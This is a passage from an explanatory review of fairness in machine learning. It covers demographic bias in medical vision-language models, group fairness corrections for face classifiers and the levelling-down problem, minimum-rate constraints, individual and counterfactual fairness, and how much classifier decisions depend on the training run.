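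Groups also differ in which diseases they have, and some diseases are harder to recognise than others. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

Another way to remove differences in case mix is to keep each case the same and change only the patient's demographics. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with 286 cases, using eight combinations of race and sex for each. It tested whether three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the correct diagnosis. There were ten significant differences between demographic groups with a basic prompt and none with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly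 between the two prompts.

Black patients accounted for four of the ten cases in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. An even split among the four groups would give 2.5, so this is weak evidence that the models perform worst for Black patients. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, which combines missed disease with other mistakes, so its results aren't directly comparable with underdiagnosis rates.

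Some models give a diagnosis even when they receive no image, such as when a hospital's software fails to retrieve the scan. *Hearsay* (2026) found that these diagnoses vary with the patient's stated demographics, in directions consistent with known disparities in chest X-ray classifiers. An auditor can check for this by rerunning the same cases without the images. Any demographic pattern that remains must come from the text.

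## Face attribute classifiers corrected for fairness

Researchers have tested most corrections for unfair image classifiers on photographs of faces, which are easy to collect and often carry labels for sex, age or ethnicity. The classifier detects an attribute such as a smile or blond hair. Detecting these attributes doesn't affect anyone's job or diagnosis, but it lets researchers compare many corrections on the same photographs.

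The two usual datasets are CelebA, with about 200,000 pictures of celebrities and 40 yes-or-no labels for each, and UTKFace, with about 23,000 pictures labelled by age, sex and ethnicity. In a typical experiment, a network learns to detect blond hair in CelebA with sex as the protected attribute, or to classify sex in UTKFace with age or ethnicity as the protected attribute.

### Where the gaps come from

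Gaps can arise when the attribute being predicted correlates with the protected attribute in the training pictures. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* that CelebA's attributes correlate with sex, and that networks learn correlations with age, sex and race even when these seem irrelevant to the task.

Suppose 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training pictures wear heavy make-up. If a picture is too blurred to show make-up, the best guess is that a woman wears it and a man doesn't. A network that learns this rule will predict make-up for some women who wear none and no make-up for some men who wear it, so its TPR and FPR will both be higher for women.

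Some researchers strengthen the correlation to make the test harder. *BAdd* (2024) describes subsets of both collections with a 90% correlation between the target and the protected attribute. *AIM-Fair* trained a smile detector on a biased sample of 20,000 CelebA pictures. The detector was right 88.2% of the time overall but only 70.1% in the worst-served group, and the equalised odds gap between the sexes was 25.3 points.

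### Thirteen corrections and five metrics

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 corrections. Four change the training data, for instance by copying pictures from small subgroups. Six change the training procedure, and three alter the network's input pictures but not the network. The study ran each correction ten times on four tasks. These were predicting blond hair in CelebA, with groups defined by sex; predicting sex in UTKFace, with groups defined by age in one task and by race in another; and recognising objects in CIFAR-10S, where some pictures are in colour and others in greyscale.

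Four of their five metrics are the statistical parity difference, the TPR gap, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, and the mean of those two gaps, ignoring signs. The fifth is the difference in error rates:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B)

A group's error rate is base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR. If one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than another, the effects can offset each other, so the difference in error rates can be close to zero even when the classifier badly violates equalised odds.

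Yang and colleagues make conflicting statements about how much the choice of metric matters. They write in the abstract that different metrics "yield significantly different assessment results", but in their list of key findings that the corrections tend to be insensitive to the metric, so a few metrics can represent all five. Their results table contains clear counterexamples to the second statement. The ranks below are out of 13, and 1st is the smallest gap.

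| Task | Correction | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace by age | Oversampling | TPR gap of 7.3 points (3rd) | FPR gap of 75.5 points, which makes it 9th on the larger gap |
| UTKFace by age | MFD | Parity difference of 5.2 points (1st) | TPR gap of 18.5 points (10th) |
| UTKFace by race | Adversarial training | Error-rate gap of 0.9 points (4th) | TPR gap of 22.8 points (last) |
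| CelebA by sex | FAAP | Parity difference of 18.5 points (3rd) | TPR gap of 52.4 points (11th) |

Oversampling copies pictures from small subgroups. MFD trains a network to imitate another while keeping its internal features similar across groups. Adversarial training penalises the network if its features reveal the protected attribute. FAAP alters each picture to hide that attribute.

The adversarial network's errors, for example, offset each other. It gave one of the two labels much more readily to one racial group, with a TPR gap of 22.8 points and an FPR gap of about 21.6, but this added almost as many errors of one kind as it prevented of the other. It came last on all four of the other metrics.

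How much the metrics agree depends on the task. The correlation between the 13 corrections' ranking by parity difference and their ranking by TPR gap is 0.99 for CIFAR-10S, 0.80 for UTKFace by race, 0.63 for CelebA and −0.09 for UTKFace by age. In that last task, the ranking by parity difference is almost no help in predicting the ranking by TPR gap.

Yang and colleagues based their key finding on correlations across all the datasets. On every metric except the TPR gap, the gaps were much larger for UTKFace by age than for CIFAR-10S. This difference can make those metrics correlate even if they rank the corrections differently within a task. Two of the five metrics were also equal in almost every case in CelebA and CIFAR-10S, because the larger of the two gaps was the TPR gap. The abstract is a better guide to choosing a correction than the key finding.

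*FairFLRep* (2025), a study of a method for repairing trained networks, found a similar pattern. The statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio tended to improve together, as expected, since both are calculated from the same selection rates. However, a smaller TPR gap did not guarantee a smaller FPR gap.

In the comparison of 13 methods, no correction was best in every case, and those that only altered the input images generally did worst. The protected attribute mattered as much as the method. On UTKFace, the lowest score any method achieved for the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate was 25.6 points between age groups and 1.6 points between racial groups. The results table omits an uncorrected network and the rates for each group, so readers can rank the corrections but can't tell whether any of them helped the people it was meant to help.

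### How a gap closes at a lower level

A gap is the difference between two rates, so it can close whether the rates are high or low. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need a specialist, and the skin clinic's classifier refers 90 of them in group A and 80 in group B. The table shows four ways to close this 10-point gap.

| | TPR in A | TPR in B | Gap | Sick patients missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
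| Before | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 30 |
| Raise B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 20 |
| Meet in the middle | 85% | 85% | 0 | 30 |
| Lower A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40 |
| Lower both | 70% | 70% | 0 | 60 |

All four changes fully satisfy equal opportunity. Lowering group A to 80% is levelling down, because the classifier misses ten more sick people in group A and finds no more in group B. Lowering both groups to 70% harms both groups.

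A classifier that ignores the picture also has no gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested general-purpose models on recognising wavy hair in CelebA, and one came close to this extreme. LLaVA-1.6 34B was right only 45% of the time but scored 97.4 for equalised odds, on a scale where higher is fairer. An ordinary classifier trained for the task was right 87% of the time and scored 81.9.

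### Why image networks get worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why corrections can push image networks towards the bottom of the table. They split a group's expected error into noise (N), from disagreement about the right label, bias (B), from patterns the model can't represent, and variance (V), from having learned on a limited sample. With any weights included in the terms, the gap between two groups' errors is

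|(N of A + B of A + V of A) − (N of B + B of B + V of B)|

Large networks can fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so the bias is close to zero. Most image collections keep only one label per picture, so they record no disagreement and the noise term is zero too. This leaves |V of A − V of B|, the difference in how well the network generalises to new pictures of each group.

Many corrections penalize any gap between the groups on the training pictures. But both groups already have a TPR near 100% on those pictures, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct. It may still disturb the training, and a network that gets worse for everyone can end up with a smaller gap on new pictures. Zietlow and colleagues suggest this only as a possible explanation for some of the methods, which are too varied for one formal analysis.

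The experiments compared published corrections with uncorrected networks on 13 CelebA attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. The corrections included oversampling, adversarial training, penalties on the gap between groups, and synthetic images. All of them improved the usual fairness metrics but lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served group. Most also lowered the true positive rate, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares across groups.

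The proposed remedy, g-SMOTE, aims to improve generalisation instead of penalising the gap. It takes a picture and several similar ones with the same target label, blends them inside an image generator and adds the synthetic face to the training data. An adaptive version tests the network on held-out pictures after each training step and makes new pictures for the group on which it performs worst. The table gives averages over 32 attributes.

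| | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | TPR gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 pictures, ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four groups, 160,000 pictures, ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, men and women, the worst-served group gained a little but the TPR gap widened, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement. With four groups, which combine sex with the true label (men without the attribute, for example), the remedy raised the worst group by 6.3 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6.

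In another test, ordinary data augmentation improved the worst group's accuracy more than g-SMOTE did. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation to the training pictures, raised it from 89.2% to 90.2%. Adaptive g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.6%, and the two together raised it to 90.3%.

### Later comparisons

Tan and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven image collections. They tuned the settings of every method, including ordinary training, and found that most corrections did not clearly beat a well-tuned ordinary classifier. They also recorded what happened to each group. One method could not run on one collection, which leaves 90 results on test pictures:

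- In 39, both groups did worse than with ordinary training.
- In 29, both groups did better.
- In 13, the better-served group gained and the other lost.
- In 9, the worse-served group gained and the other lost.

The last outcome, the trade-off people usually expect from a fairness correction, was the rarest. Tan and colleagues had even selected the models on separate validation pictures to avoid harming either group where possible.

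A better fairness score can hide a loss of accuracy in both groups. On CelebA, GapReg, which penalises the gap between the groups during training, raised the equalised odds score from 81.9 to 93.9. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% in the worse-served group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% in the other.

RandAugment was the only method that improved results for both groups on all seven collections. The accuracy gap between the groups widened in five of the seven, although Tan and colleagues credit the method with consistent gains in parity.

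Some corrections do shift performance from one group to the other. In the CelebA hair test in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the largest errors, raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 77.6% to 78.4% but lowered it for the other from about 83.9% to 80.6%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy for both groups. For tabular data, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that larger fairness gains came with lower selection rates and TPRs for the privileged group and higher rates for the other group. Zietlow and colleagues' theory predicts this contrast, since simpler models still make errors on the training data, which a correction can redistribute.

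Corrections can look better on artificially biased data. In *AIM-Fair*'s smile test, a method called LfF raised the worst group's accuracy from 70.1% to 77.5% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. Tan and colleagues suspect that artificial correlations, such as between a bird's species and the background, are easier to remove than gaps between social groups. A correction that works on CelebA may also fail on images from other sources. Several corrections to chest X-ray networks failed when researchers moved the networks between hospitals.

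### The case for minimum performance levels

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a natural result of making equality the target. Equal opportunity requires two groups to have the same true positive rate but doesn't specify what that rate should be. Developers therefore choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies it, and changing decisions on borderline cases in both groups preserves the most accuracy.

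Suppose the classifier gives one patient a 45% chance of needing a specialist and another a 20% chance, and both estimates are reliable. Referring the first patient lowers the chance of a correct label from 55% to 45%, while referring the second lowers it from 80% to 20%. Raising group B's TPR to 90% would mean referring many patients like the second one. Accuracy falls less if the classifier refers a few more borderline patients in B and turns away a few in A, so the two rates meet at around 85%. The patients turned away in A lose their appointments only because this equalizes the rates with the least loss of accuracy.

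Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from the guides to Fairlearn and AIF360 and saw this pattern, with one group's rate rising and the other's falling. They describe two conditions under which it does not occur:

- **Model selection fails.** If developers measure the gap only on pictures the network has already memorised, they can't tell which version is fairer on new ones. This is how Mittelstadt and colleagues interpret the results of Zietlow's team, of which Russell was also a member.
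- **The model can't treat the groups differently.** It may have no information about who belongs to which group, or may be too simple to use it.

Under these two conditions, the gap may close because every group's results get worse, whereas in ordinary levelling down at least one disadvantaged group usually gains something.

Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for each group separately:

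P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ m, for every group g

With m at 85%, the clinic must raise group B from 80% to 85% and has no reason to change group A, so a gap of 5 points remains. With m at 90%, the gap closes without making anyone in A worse off. In a demonstration on census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the selection rate for women to the men's level without changing the men's rate, but overall accuracy was lower than under an ordinary parity constraint. They showed the full range of trade-offs only on the training data, because the curves were noisy on test data.

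A classifier can meet a floor for the TPR alone by referring everyone, so the floor must be combined with a limit on false positives or some other penalty. Someone also has to choose the floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it forces a discussion of how much harm is acceptable in a particular use. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, implements such floors. In one example, it requires a TPR of at least 70% for every group in a collection of skin images.

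Mittelstadt and colleagues also draw on law. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents were now formally equal but still had no public pool to use. Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down in this way can deepen stigma and division as well as waste a benefit, but they accept that it can sometimes serve a larger purpose. For example, a county in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, as a step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples.

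### When there is not enough for everyone

Strict egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it benefits no one. Most people find this hard to accept for cancer detection, where finding a tumour in one patient doesn't stop a doctor from finding one in another. The view is more plausible when a classifier distributes something scarce.

Suppose the clinic has only 170 appointments and gives 90 to sick patients in group A and 80 to sick patients in group B. It can't raise B to 85 without taking five appointments from A. The clinic would still help 170 patients, so the argument for the change has to be about equality. People with the same need have the same claim on a limited supply, and sick patients in B had a smaller chance of getting an appointment.

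Mittelstadt and colleagues can accept this change, because A's loss is necessary for B's gain and so doesn't count as levelling down in their sense. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly separates reductions that a limited supply requires from those that a fairness method adds. The disagreement is about giving each group 80 appointments and leaving ten unused. A strict egalitarian would call that an improvement on 90 and 80. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can call it better in one respect but worse overall.

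An ordinary fairness constraint can't distinguish these cases, because the classifier isn't given the number of available appointments. A smile detector doesn't distribute anything scarce, so the reply doesn't justify making one less accurate.

Defenders of parity can take a more modest position. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses using group comparisons to check for structural injustice, which doesn't require anyone to close the gap by whatever means are easiest. It also warns that a rule based on minimum levels can level down if it compares groups. If the rule requires equal shares of each group to be above the minimum, lowering the share in every group can satisfy it. A fixed floor for each group avoids that problem.

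### Reducing gaps across intersections

Most of these corrections handle one protected attribute at a time. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use a measure that covers any number of groups and labels at once. For statistical parity, it is the mutual information between a person's group and the predicted label:

I(G; Ŷ) = Σ P(g, ŷ) × log [P(g, ŷ) ÷ (P(g) × P(ŷ))]

The sum runs over every combination of group g and label ŷ. If labels are independent of groups, each fraction equals 1, so its logarithm and the total are both zero. Any dependence makes the total positive. Training minimises the network's prediction error plus η × I(G; Ŷ), where a larger η puts more weight on parity.

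Monnier and colleagues divided CelebA into four groups by combining sex with the label "chubby". They trained one network to detect smiles and another to classify hair as blond, brown or black. For smiles, the parity differences between pairs of groups shrank as η increased. For hair colour, the strongest setting reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%. A weaker setting achieved much of the same reduction in mutual information with a smaller loss of accuracy.

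Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. If hair colours occur at different rates among the men and women in the pictures, a perfect classifier fails statistical parity, and enforcing parity requires mislabelling some people. Monnier and colleagues argue that departing from the data can be desirable when the data are biased, as they may be in hiring, but that argument is much weaker for hair colour. Statistical parity was the only fairness metric they tested on CelebA, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can equalise TPRs or FPRs across the four groups.

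Like Kearns and colleagues' measure, this one also gives little weight to small groups. If the overall selection rate is 50%, a group that makes up 0.2% of the pictures and has a selection rate of 10% adds less to the total than a group that makes up 40% of the pictures and has a selection rate of 45%. CelebA has hundreds of times as many women without the "chubby" label as with it, so the total could fall by 96% while a large gap remained for the smaller group. Monnier and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become less reliable when a group has few examples.

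They also compared MIFair with an earlier method on census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. An uncorrected network was right 84.6% of the time. Near the strongest setting, MIFair was right 78.8% of the time and the earlier method 60.2%. MIFair had the lower mutual information, but the earlier method had the smaller total deviation from the average selection rate, 0.08 against 0.19. A program that predicted $50,000 or less for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and have perfect parity on both measures, because about 75% of people in the data earn that amount or less.

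## Similar people, different results

The corrections for face classifiers change how many errors are made in each group, but they don't determine which members of the group are misclassified. Two classifiers can have identical error rates in every group and still treat individuals very differently.

In both groups, the skin clinic's classifier refers 80% of the patients who need a specialist and 10% of those who don't. It could reach those rates by missing the faintest fifth of the dangerous moles and referring the most alarming tenth of the harmless ones. It could also reach them by recognising every mole correctly and then reversing one positive label in five and one negative label in ten at random. Either way, 100 sick patients in group A get no appointment, and any metric calculated from the four counts has the same value for both versions. The difference would matter to patients who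 sent in a second photograph, because the faint-mole version would probably turn away the same people again, while the random version would turn away only 4% of sick patients twice.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that classifiers can pass a test for equal accuracy across groups and still give every person conflicting labels. Suppose ten classifiers each mislabel a different tenth of every group. Each is 90% accurate for every group, so all ten pass the test, but every person gets a wrong label from one of them.

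### A limit on unequal treatment

Individual fairness is the condition that people who are similar for the task get similar outcomes. Dwork and colleagues, whose objections to statistical parity came up in the hiring case, define it with a limit for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to each outcome for person x, and D is the difference between two people's sets. With only two outcomes, D is the difference in their probability of a positive label. On the right, d is the distance between the two people on a similarity measure made for the task, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. If two patients are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of an appointment, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

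The definition compares people's chances before the decision, so a lottery can satisfy it. If the measure treats all patients who need a specialist as alike, the random version of the clinic's classifier is fair to them because each has an 80% chance. The faint-mole version is unfair because some have a 100% chance and others have no chance. A measure that places faint moles far from obvious ones would allow most of that difference.

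A fixed threshold can give similar people very different results. If a clinic uses a threshold of 0.5, a patient who scores 0.49 has no chance of an appointment and one who scores 0.51 is certain to get one. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) studies people who can change their features to get a better result, such as applicants who take up an activity to impress a college. It proves that, under mild conditions, a fixed threshold always violates individual fairness and a random one can satisfy it. A random threshold also works when nobody changes their features. If the clinic drew a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for each patient, with every value equally likely, the two patients would have chances of 45% and 55%. The drawback is that the clinic would sometimes refuse a patient who scores 0.58 and accept one who scores 0.42.

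A classifier can also satisfy individual fairness without being useful. For example, a clinic that gave every patient a 30% chance of an appointment would treat them all alike but help few of them. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat individual fairness as a constraint and look for the most useful classifier that satisfies it.

This approach depends on the measure of similarity between people, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying one among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Some decisions already rely on something close to such a measure. Lenders, for example, use credit scores.

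### Why pixels are a poor measure

A lender can compare two applicants by income and repayment history, but a photograph contains only the brightness and colour of each pixel, and the distance between two pictures' pixels is a bad measure of how alike the people are. A smile detector should treat equally broad smiles on a pale and a dark face as similar, and a smiling and an unsmiling picture of one person as different. Pixel distance gives the opposite result, because a smile changes a small area around the mouth, while a darker skin tone changes most of the face.

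Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, measure similarity inside a generative model instead. Their method, LASSI, uses a model called Glow, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, its latent code, and can turn the code back into the same picture. Subtracting the average code of faces without pale skin from the average code of faces with it gives a direction, a. Moving a face's code z along that direction makes the skin paler or darker. The faces that count as similar to the original are those on a short line through its code:

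S(x) = {z + t × a, for every t from −ε to ε}

A regulator would choose the attribute and the limit ε. LASSI trains a network to give all the faces on the line similar internal features. A statistical procedure then calculates how far apart these features can be and how far they could move before the label changed. If the first distance is smaller than the second, every face on the line gets the same label, with high probability. Peychev and colleagues measure the share of test faces for which they can prove this.

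The table gives that share for smile detection on 312 CelebA pictures, with the direction calculated in two ways. The first uses the difference between average codes. The second uses a line perpendicular to the boundary that best separates faces with the attribute from faces without it.

| Attribute varied | Average codes: ordinary training | Average codes: LASSI | Boundary: ordinary training | Boundary: LASSI |
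|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 98.8% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 98.8% | 73.1% | 97.9% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 98.8% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.4% | 91.3% | 11.5% | 98.8% |

Accuracy stayed between 85.6% and 86.8% throughout. On FairFace, the task was to tell whether a person is over 30, and the edits varied how Black the face looked. The share there rose from 5.7% to 95.0% on 343 pictures.

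The low figures for ordinary training mean that, for nearly every face, the procedure couldn't prove that the network would never change its label. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the label did change. The ordinary network's result for blond hair also rises from 3.4% to 71.4% when only the definition of similarity changes. Peychev and colleagues suggest that the boundary direction may include fewer of the attributes that tend to accompany the intended one. They also warn that the proofs hold only for faces Glow can produce, so a person might see two faces as similar even though they are not on the same line.

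### Changing the sex of a face

A simpler test is to edit photographs and count how often the label changes. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, did this with InstructPix2Pix, a program that edits pictures from written instructions. They changed the apparent sex of faces from CelebA and LFW, another public face collection, and kept the rest of each picture as unchanged as possible. A classifier is "counterfactually fair" if it gives the original and edited pictures the same label. This is closely related to individual fairness, but it compares each person only with an edited version of themselves.

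The table gives results for detecting blond hair in CelebA. The last column is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between the sexes, measured on the unedited test pictures.

| Training | Accuracy | Labels changed by the edit | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Ordinary, with edited faces added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 points |
| CP | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
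| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 points |
| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points |

CP penalises the network for treating a face and its edited version differently. It removed three-quarters of the label changes, but the gap between real women and real men grew. LASSI had looked successful on Glow's edits, but in this test nearly as many labels changed with it as with ordinary training, so a network that withstands one program's edits may not withstand another's. The test has 230 pairs of pictures, so the difference between 9.7% with LASSI and 10.3% with ordinary training is about one pair.

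Jung and colleagues explain CP's result with hair length, which differs between the women and men in CelebA. The edit changes a person's jaw or beard but not their hair, so a network that can no longer use the jaw as a clue relies more on the hair. Both pictures in an edited pair have the same hair, so the network gives them the same label and passes the test. The group gap remains or widens, though, because real women and men still differ in hair length.

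They tested this by editing hair length instead. The label changed for 15.3% of faces with ordinary training, 20.4% with CP and 10.9% with CKD, their own method. CKD averages an ordinary network's internal features for the two pictures in a pair, then trains a new network to match that average on both pictures. They also proved that if the edit never changes a classifier's predictions, the classifier's equalised odds gap is at most the biggest change in prediction that a feature like hair length can cause. A classifier that ignores such features therefore has a small gap, but one that uses them may have a large gap or none.

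Earlier studies of tabular data had found that achieving counterfactual fairness could also achieve group fairness. Jung and colleagues argue that results for images differ because of what the data record. A table records a person's sex as a fixed fact that other features may depend on, whereas a photograph shows signs of sex that only tend to appear together with features such as long hair or jewellery.

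Corrections aimed at groups didn't reliably help individuals either. For smile detection on LFW, one correction, combined with edited training faces, reduced the equalised odds gap from 7.7 to 2.5 points, but label changes went from 18.1% to 19.4%. That rise is only about two of the 144 pairs, so it is safest to call it no improvement. Jung and colleagues conclude that group corrections have a minimal effect on label changes, but in their CelebA results, reweighting the training data nearly halved both the gap and the share of labels that changed.

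### When the edit changes something else

All these tests assume that the edit alters only the intended attribute, which is hard to achieve. Jung and colleagues made 720 edited pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, and asked five people to judge each one. After they discarded every pair with fewer than three favourable votes, 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs remained, less than a third of each set. A second panel agreed that sex had changed correctly in 97% and 99% of these, respectively, and that three other attributes, including the smile, had stayed the same in 96% and 94%. Faces that are easy to edit convincingly may also be faces that a classifier handles differently from the rest.

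InstructPix2Pix tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features, so Jung and colleagues added make-up to the list of changes that the judges should accept, although it isn't a sex characteristic. If a label changes in such a pair, the cause could be either an altered feature, such as the jaw, or the missing make-up.

Other editing methods behave in the same way. *CAD-VAE* (2025) describes a model that, in experiments on CelebA, added make-up to women's faces and moustaches to men's. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that, when used to make a face male, kept the hair length and removed the make-up, because make-up has the stronger statistical link with sex in the training pictures. For combinations that are rare in CelebA, such as a woman with a beard, the method made the requested change about 1% of the time, compared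 with 75% for a rival method. Neither behaviour is ideal for an auditor, because an editor that keeps to familiar combinations changes several attributes at once, while one that forces the change produces faces unlike any the classifier has learned from, so an unexpected label may be due to the unusual picture.

Tighter instructions can help. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses one fixed instruction for every picture. It changes only the race and gender of the face and requires the background, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age to stay the same. The test shows a model two versions of one photograph and makes it choose between them when asked about income, education and perceived safety. Because the model can't answer that they are equal, even a slight leaning could appear as a consistent preference. The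 results therefore measure the direction of a bias better than its size.

### Equalised odds by lottery

One well-known method of correcting classifiers for group fairness treats individuals unequally by design. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to make any trained classifier satisfy equalised odds without retraining it. The method needs only each person's score and group, so it works for photographs as well as for the credit scores used in the paper's demonstration.

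Using a different threshold for each group is the obvious approach, but equalised odds requires the TPR and the FPR to match together, and there may be no pair of thresholds that achieves this. Suppose the clinic buys a classifier that reads group A's photographs better than group B's:

| Group and threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.7 | 60% | 10% |
| A, 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| A, 0.3 | 90% | 40% |
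| B, 0.5 | 70% | 20% |

If the classifier is worse for group B at every threshold, it can't lift B to A's level. Group A's results have to come down to a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and none of A's thresholds gives that combination. Hardt and colleagues mix two of them. For each patient in group A, the clinic uses the threshold of 0.3 with a probability of one-third and 0.7 with a probability of two-thirds:

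- TPR: ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 60% = 70%
- FPR: ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%

Patients in group A who score above 0.7 always get an appointment, and those below 0.3 never do. Everyone in between has a one in three chance of getting one. If the group has 500 sick and 500 healthy people, 300 patients score in between, half of them sick, and 100 of the 300 get an appointment. A patient who scores 0.31 can get an appointment while one who scores 0.69 does not. Compared with using a fixed threshold of 0.5, the clinic misses 50 more sick people in group A and refers the same number of healthy people, and the lottery does not help group B.

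That is levelling down. Hardt and colleagues answer that their rule makes a classifier only as useful as its performance for the worst-served group, which gives the clinic a strong reason to collect better data on group B. This is a good argument if the clinic can improve the classifier, but patients in group A are worse off until it does.

Whether the lottery is unfair to individuals depends on whom one compares. Two people in group A with the same score have the same chance of an appointment, so their treatment satisfies the definition by Dwork and colleagues. But a patient in group B who scores 0.6 is certain of an appointment, while one in group A with that score has one chance in three. If the scores mean the same thing in both groups, these two patients are similar, yet their chances differ by 67 percentage points. The lottery also makes the chance of an appointment jump at scores of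 0.3 and 0.7, whereas a threshold drawn evenly from a range would make it change gradually.

Equal opportunity, which requires only the TPRs to match, needs no lottery if the scores are fine-grained. The clinic could give group A a fixed threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 at which its TPR is 70%. Group A's FPR would then be lower than group B's.

### Decisions that depend on the training run

Even when a classifier doesn't randomize its decisions, they can depend on chance because training involves random choices. Long and colleagues measured this on tabular data about students. They trained ten versions of a classifier, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), and then applied fairness corrections to each.

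Before correction, the versions mostly agreed about individual students. After one correction, predictions were consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were about as consistent as coin flips. On 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, corrections cut the mean of the TPR and FPR gaps from 28 points to 4 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. The corrections did very well on these usual measures, but two of them made scores much less stable for the half of students whose scores varied most. A third produced versions that agreed on 90% of students, so the instability isn't inevitable.

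Adding a fairness requirement can leave more room for disagreement between classifiers. Long and colleagues illustrate why with a classifier that has one threshold. Without a fairness limit, a single threshold value makes the fewest errors. That value has a mean gap of 15 points, so a limit of 10 points excludes it. The best remaining options are two values, one on each side, which are equally accurate and equally fair, so the metrics provide no basis for choosing between them. People who fall between the two get a positive label under one and a negative label under the other. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) similarly found that the same correction method can affect a given person in one run and not in another.

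Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead of the seed. They define a person's self-consistency as the probability that two versions of a classifier agree about that person. If B versions split into B₀ negative and B₁ positive labels, it is

1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the Broward County data that ProPublica had published. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their label depended on which model was used. The average gaps in error rates between racial groups were relatively small, and self-consistency was almost the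 same in both groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the disagreement. The researchers tested their own models, so the result doesn't show that Northpointe's score is arbitrary.

Arbitrariness can also affect some groups more than others. In census data on income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less stable than those for women. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the datasets they tested were close to fair before any correction, once they accounted for arbitrariness.

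Both teams recommend combining many versions. Long and colleagues average the scores. This made the corrected models as stable as the uncorrected ones, using 30 versions for the Brazilian data and 17 for the other student data. The averaged models also stayed fair between groups, though there is no proof that they always will. Cooper and colleagues have the versions vote and make no prediction for people on whom the versions disagree, leaving those cases to some other process. Neither method makes a label correct, since even 101 versions that agree can all be wrong.

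These two studies tested only tabular data, and training dozens of large image networks would take far more computation. There is reason to expect the same problem with images because, according to Zietlow and colleagues, most of an image network's error is variance, the error that changes from one training sample to the next.

### Where the individual approach falls short

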